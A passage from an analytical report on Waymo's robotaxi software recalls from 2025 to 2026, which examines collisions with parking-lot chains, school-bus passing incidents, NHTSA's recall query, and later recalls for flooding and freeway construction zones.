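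Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, described NHTSA as "finding no systemic safety violations", which goes beyond the reasons that Reuters reported. NHTSA closed the case partly because Waymo had recalled its software, so the closing was not a finding that the software was sound. NHTSA also ended an investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, with a recall. It had opened that case three days before Waymo's, over sudden braking that led to rear-end collisions.

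NHTSA's closing of PE24016 does not certify that the new software works, since the agency published no test of it. NHTSA can also act again after closing an investigation, and it reserved the right to do so if new circumstances warranted it when it closed its investigation of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, according to Newsday. Less than three months after closing PE24016, NHTSA (2025) opened another investigation of Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, after a car drove around a stopped school bus as students were getting off.

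## Collisions after the fix and Waymo's later recalls, 2025 to 2026

After receiving the new software, Waymo's cars had at least seven collisions with chains and barrier arms between April and September 2025, all at 8 mph or less and with no reported injuries. Waymo had said only that the software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, so the later ones would count against that claim only if collisions had not become rarer.

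### Six chains and a barrier arm

Three of the collisions happened in the morning. In April 2025, a car in Tempe turned right into a parking lot at 10:13 and hit a metal chain across the entrance at 2 mph. The collision damaged the car and the pole holding the chain, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10631* (2025). Also in April, a car in Phoenix turned left into a lot at 7:21 and hit the chain at the entrance at 5 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11297* (2025). In September, a car crossing a group of parking lots in Austin hit a chain at the west exit at 10:37. It was travelling at 8 mph, the highest speed of the seven. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11805* (2025) lists the University of Texas police as the investigating agency.

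The other three chains closed off sections of parking lots, and the cars hit them between midnight and 3:15 a.m. In May, a car turning into a lot in Tempe hit a chain with its front left side at 4 mph (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-10891*, 2025). The other two collisions happened in Los Angeles in June. One car was already inside the lot and moving at 2 mph (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-11193*, 2025). The other had just turned in from the street and was moving at 7 mph (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-11239*, 2025).

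Under the moderate braking assumed earlier, a car stops from 8 mph in about 2.1 metres. In the 64-beam laser scanner example, the gap between beams shrinks to the width of a chain when the chain is 3.3 metres away. Even the Austin car would have had room to stop after that point, though not much once the system's reaction time is included, and the slower cars would have had more. Sparse laser returns at long range are therefore a poor explanation for these collisions.

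They don't explain the barrier arm collision. In July 2025, at 4:11 a.m., a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed arm at the entrance to a parking lot, then drove forward into it at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467* (2025). The system had presumably detected the arm, since the car stopped for it. The Phoenix collision of December 2022, the earliest that NHTSA cited, was similar.

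Five of the six chain collisions happened before NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 July 2025. Waymo had reported two of them by June and the other three in July, so when the agency closed the case, it probably had evidence that the cars were still hitting chains.

### Whether the collisions became rarer

The table sorts the collisions identified in public crash reports by type of barrier. It leaves out the collisions with the construction fence, the portable barrier and the folding barricade in 2024, which were doubtful matches for the recall.

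| Barrier | Dec 2022 to Dec 2024 | Jan to Sept 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanging chain | 3 | 6 |
| Closed barrier arm | 1 | 1 |
| Barrier arm coming down | 2 | None identified |
| Moving or partly open gate | 7 | None identified |

Both columns are minimum counts, so the zeros are not good enough evidence that the new software ended collisions with moving gates but did not change collisions with chains.

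A sound comparison would divide all barrier collisions in each period by the driverless miles in that period, which isn't possible with the available numbers. Waymo's total of 16 for the recall apparently omits the Tempe gate collision of November 2023 and may include contacts that never became crash reports. The seven later collisions all come from crash reports, some of which arrive late. For example, Waymo learned of the damage to the Phoenix chain on 26 June 2025, at least eight weeks after the collision.

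The reporting rules also changed on 16 June 2025, when NHTSA's third amendment to the Standing General Order took effect. According to the release notes for Waymo's public safety data (Waymo, 2025), the property damage threshold for reporting a crash without injuries rose from any amount to more than $1,000. Below that amount, companies must report a crash only if it involved a single vehicle or if their own vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. A car that drives into a chain meets both conditions, so the change should have removed few barrier collisions from the record. The change is a bigger problem for comparisons with human drivers. Waymo stopped publishing its comparison for minor property damage because no human benchmark follows the same rule.

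Mileage is the other difficulty. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the Insurance Institute's study of Waymo's crash rate, give the company's driverless miles for 2024 as 20.9 million in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles, or 39.4 million in all. At least 12 of the 16 recall collisions happened that year: the nine that Waymo added and three of those NHTSA cited. That gives a rough rate for the period before the fix:

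12 collisions ÷ 39.4 million miles ≈ 0.30 per million miles.

Waymo's 2025 mileage has to be estimated. NHTSA wrote in October 2025 that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. The fleet had driven roughly 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, judging from the 2024 figures and Waymo's earlier total of 7.14 million. That leaves about 50 million miles for January to July 2025, with perhaps 20 million more by the end of September. At the old rate, 70 million miles would have produced about 21 collisions.

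The seven identified collisions are a third of that number. If fewer than 14 others went unidentified, the rate fell, and Waymo's statement would be at least partly right. But NHTSA did not specify whether all of the 100 million miles were driverless, and the estimate mixes Waymo's own count for 2024 with public reports for 2025. The estimate therefore makes the claim plausible but does not confirm it.

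There is little evidence that Waymo's fix reduced collisions with chains. Three were identified in about 50 million miles. At that rate, about four would be expected in the next 70 million, and there were at least six. These numbers are too small to show that chain collisions became more common. The rate could even have fallen, because four of the 16 recall collisions have no firm match among the crash reports. If all four involved chains, the expected number would be about ten.

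Cumulative mileage can give misleading collision rates. Dividing the 2025 collisions by 100 million miles would make the new software look better than it was, because that total includes miles driven in earlier years. Totals in the press may also be out of date. Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* gave a reported 170 million miles after the June 2026 recall, but at two million miles a week from July 2025, the total would have been more than 190 million by then. Waymo's driverless cars also did not use freeways before 2025. Freeways have no parking-lot chains, so including freeway miles would lower the collision rate per mile even if the cars handled chains no better.

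### The school-bus recall

Waymo filed its next recall on 10 December 2025, for cars that passed stopped school buses, and this time traced the fault to a particular software release. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the ADS already had features to stop it from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The system then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

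An update that introduced the fault had been sent wirelessly across the fleet by mid-September. The first known incident occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. All 3,067 affected cars had the correction by 17 November.

A week later, Tanya Topka, the director of ODI, emailed Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district, which had documented 19 violations. She asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at pickup and drop-off times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned to "file a recall for the fix" (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days after the email. The company had started to analyse the comparative risk on 30 October, so the email may only have sped up the decision. Waymo filed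 the recall 23 days after it finished the repair, compared with 137 days for the gates and chains recall.

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, but no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered the software sufficient and refused to suspend service near schools; the recall did not require a suspension.

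### The recall query of November 2026

The violations continued. The Robot Report wrote that the Austin district had already complained of five violations after Waymo's assurance that updates would solve the problem. Some or all of those five may have happened during the rollout, when part of the fleet still had the old software, but that cannot explain the incidents of January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order recalls, is examining one from 12 January and others like it. The NTSB named a second incident, from 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. By then the district had counted 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported.

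On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original school-bus investigation with recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query concerns whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", and "a majority" of them came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quoted both phrases from the agency's filing and noted that the total was hidden.

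Without the total, the majority is hard to interpret because the two periods differ in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and another 50 weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. Subtracting an assumed 14 weeks for school holidays leaves 36 weeks with school buses on the road, four times as many as before the repair. If the fix had cut weekly incidents by three quarters, the two periods would have had equal counts. A majority after the fix therefore rules out a weekly reduction of more than about 75 percent, but it is compatible with a reduction of half. The improvement per mile could be larger, since Waymo's fleet grew. If NHTSA's count ended early in 2026, however, the two periods were similar in length, and a majority after the fix would be much worse news for Waymo.

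Waymo presented the software as a correction of a specific error, so a partial improvement may not be good enough. Such an error should more or less disappear once corrected. If cars kept passing school buses, the correction may have been incomplete, or a later release may have brought back the behaviour that the August release introduced. Some of the incidents may also have had a different cause from the start, in which case the remedy could have worked exactly as Waymo described and the recall would still have been too narrow.

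Waymo says in its defence that it has had no citations since March 2026. This carries some weight because the period includes the first months of a new school year. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. Waymo says that the first known incident of September 2025 led to no citation, and that it found the incident through its own monitoring.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, stated that NHTSA would use the query to determine whether the fix had failed. Opening the query did not mean the agency had found that it had. If NHTSA concludes that the fix was inadequate, it can seek another one. The agency has the dates of the incidents and the repair, and a school district in Austin has cameras on its buses.

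The query does not cover gates and chains, although the same test could be applied to them with 26 December 2024 as the dividing date. At least six chain collisions happened after that date. NHTSA has good reason to look at the buses first, because nobody films parking-lot chains as systematically as Austin films its school buses, and a car driving past children as they leave a bus is a much greater hazard than a bent chain.

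### Recalls filed before a final remedy

In 2026 Waymo started to file recalls while it was still working on the repair. On 20 April, a car without passengers detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could operate. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, after this one event, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had decided on the recall over gates and chains only after 16 collisions and more than two years. Losing control of a car in deep water is more dangerous than scraping a mirror, which explains at least part of the difference.

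The restrictions were an interim remedy for all 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report once it had one. Such limits protect people immediately but lose the company some business. They also leave the software fault in place, so their success depends on Waymo predicting where it will flood.

The next recall concerned freeway construction zones. Six cars had driven past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles on 17 June. At that point, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described the remedy as still to come. In the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, Waymo wrote that it had begun updating the cars on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June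 and updated every car by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and stop prioritising other freeway hazards over them.

Within about three months, cars were entering closed freeway lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Waymo filed a recall over the closed lanes, and it stopped freeway trips while it worked on a remedy. It filed another recall over cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem it had already fixed.

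| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | State of the repair at filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates and chains | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | Complete for 137 days |
| School buses | 10 Dec 2025 | 3,067 | Complete for 23 days |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Operating limits only |
| Freeway construction zones | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted, update just begun |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 Nov 2026 | 4,488 (press figure) | Freeway driving stopped, remedy in development |
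| Manual traffic control | 19 Nov 2026 | 4,488 (press figure) | Complete |

The rising totals mostly reflect the growth of the fleet, since each recall covered nearly every car that could have the fault. The November figure is the least certain. Rivers gave 4,488 vehicles for each recall, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* noted a report of 3,871, which is the June number and may have been copied from there. Waymo filed the barrier recall on the seventh working day after its Safety Board's decision. The gap was six working days for the school buses, eight for the floods and seven for the construction zones, so the delay in May 2025 was normal for the company.

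The November incidents cast some doubt on the June remedy, much as the later school-bus incidents did on the December one. Waymo described the new problem as cars inadvertently entering closed lanes in unusual circumstances, which may be a separate fault. California's Department of Motor Vehicles considered the problem recurring, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo filed the two recalls days later (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). None of Waymo's federal recalls had by itself taken a car off a road, but the state could do so immediately.
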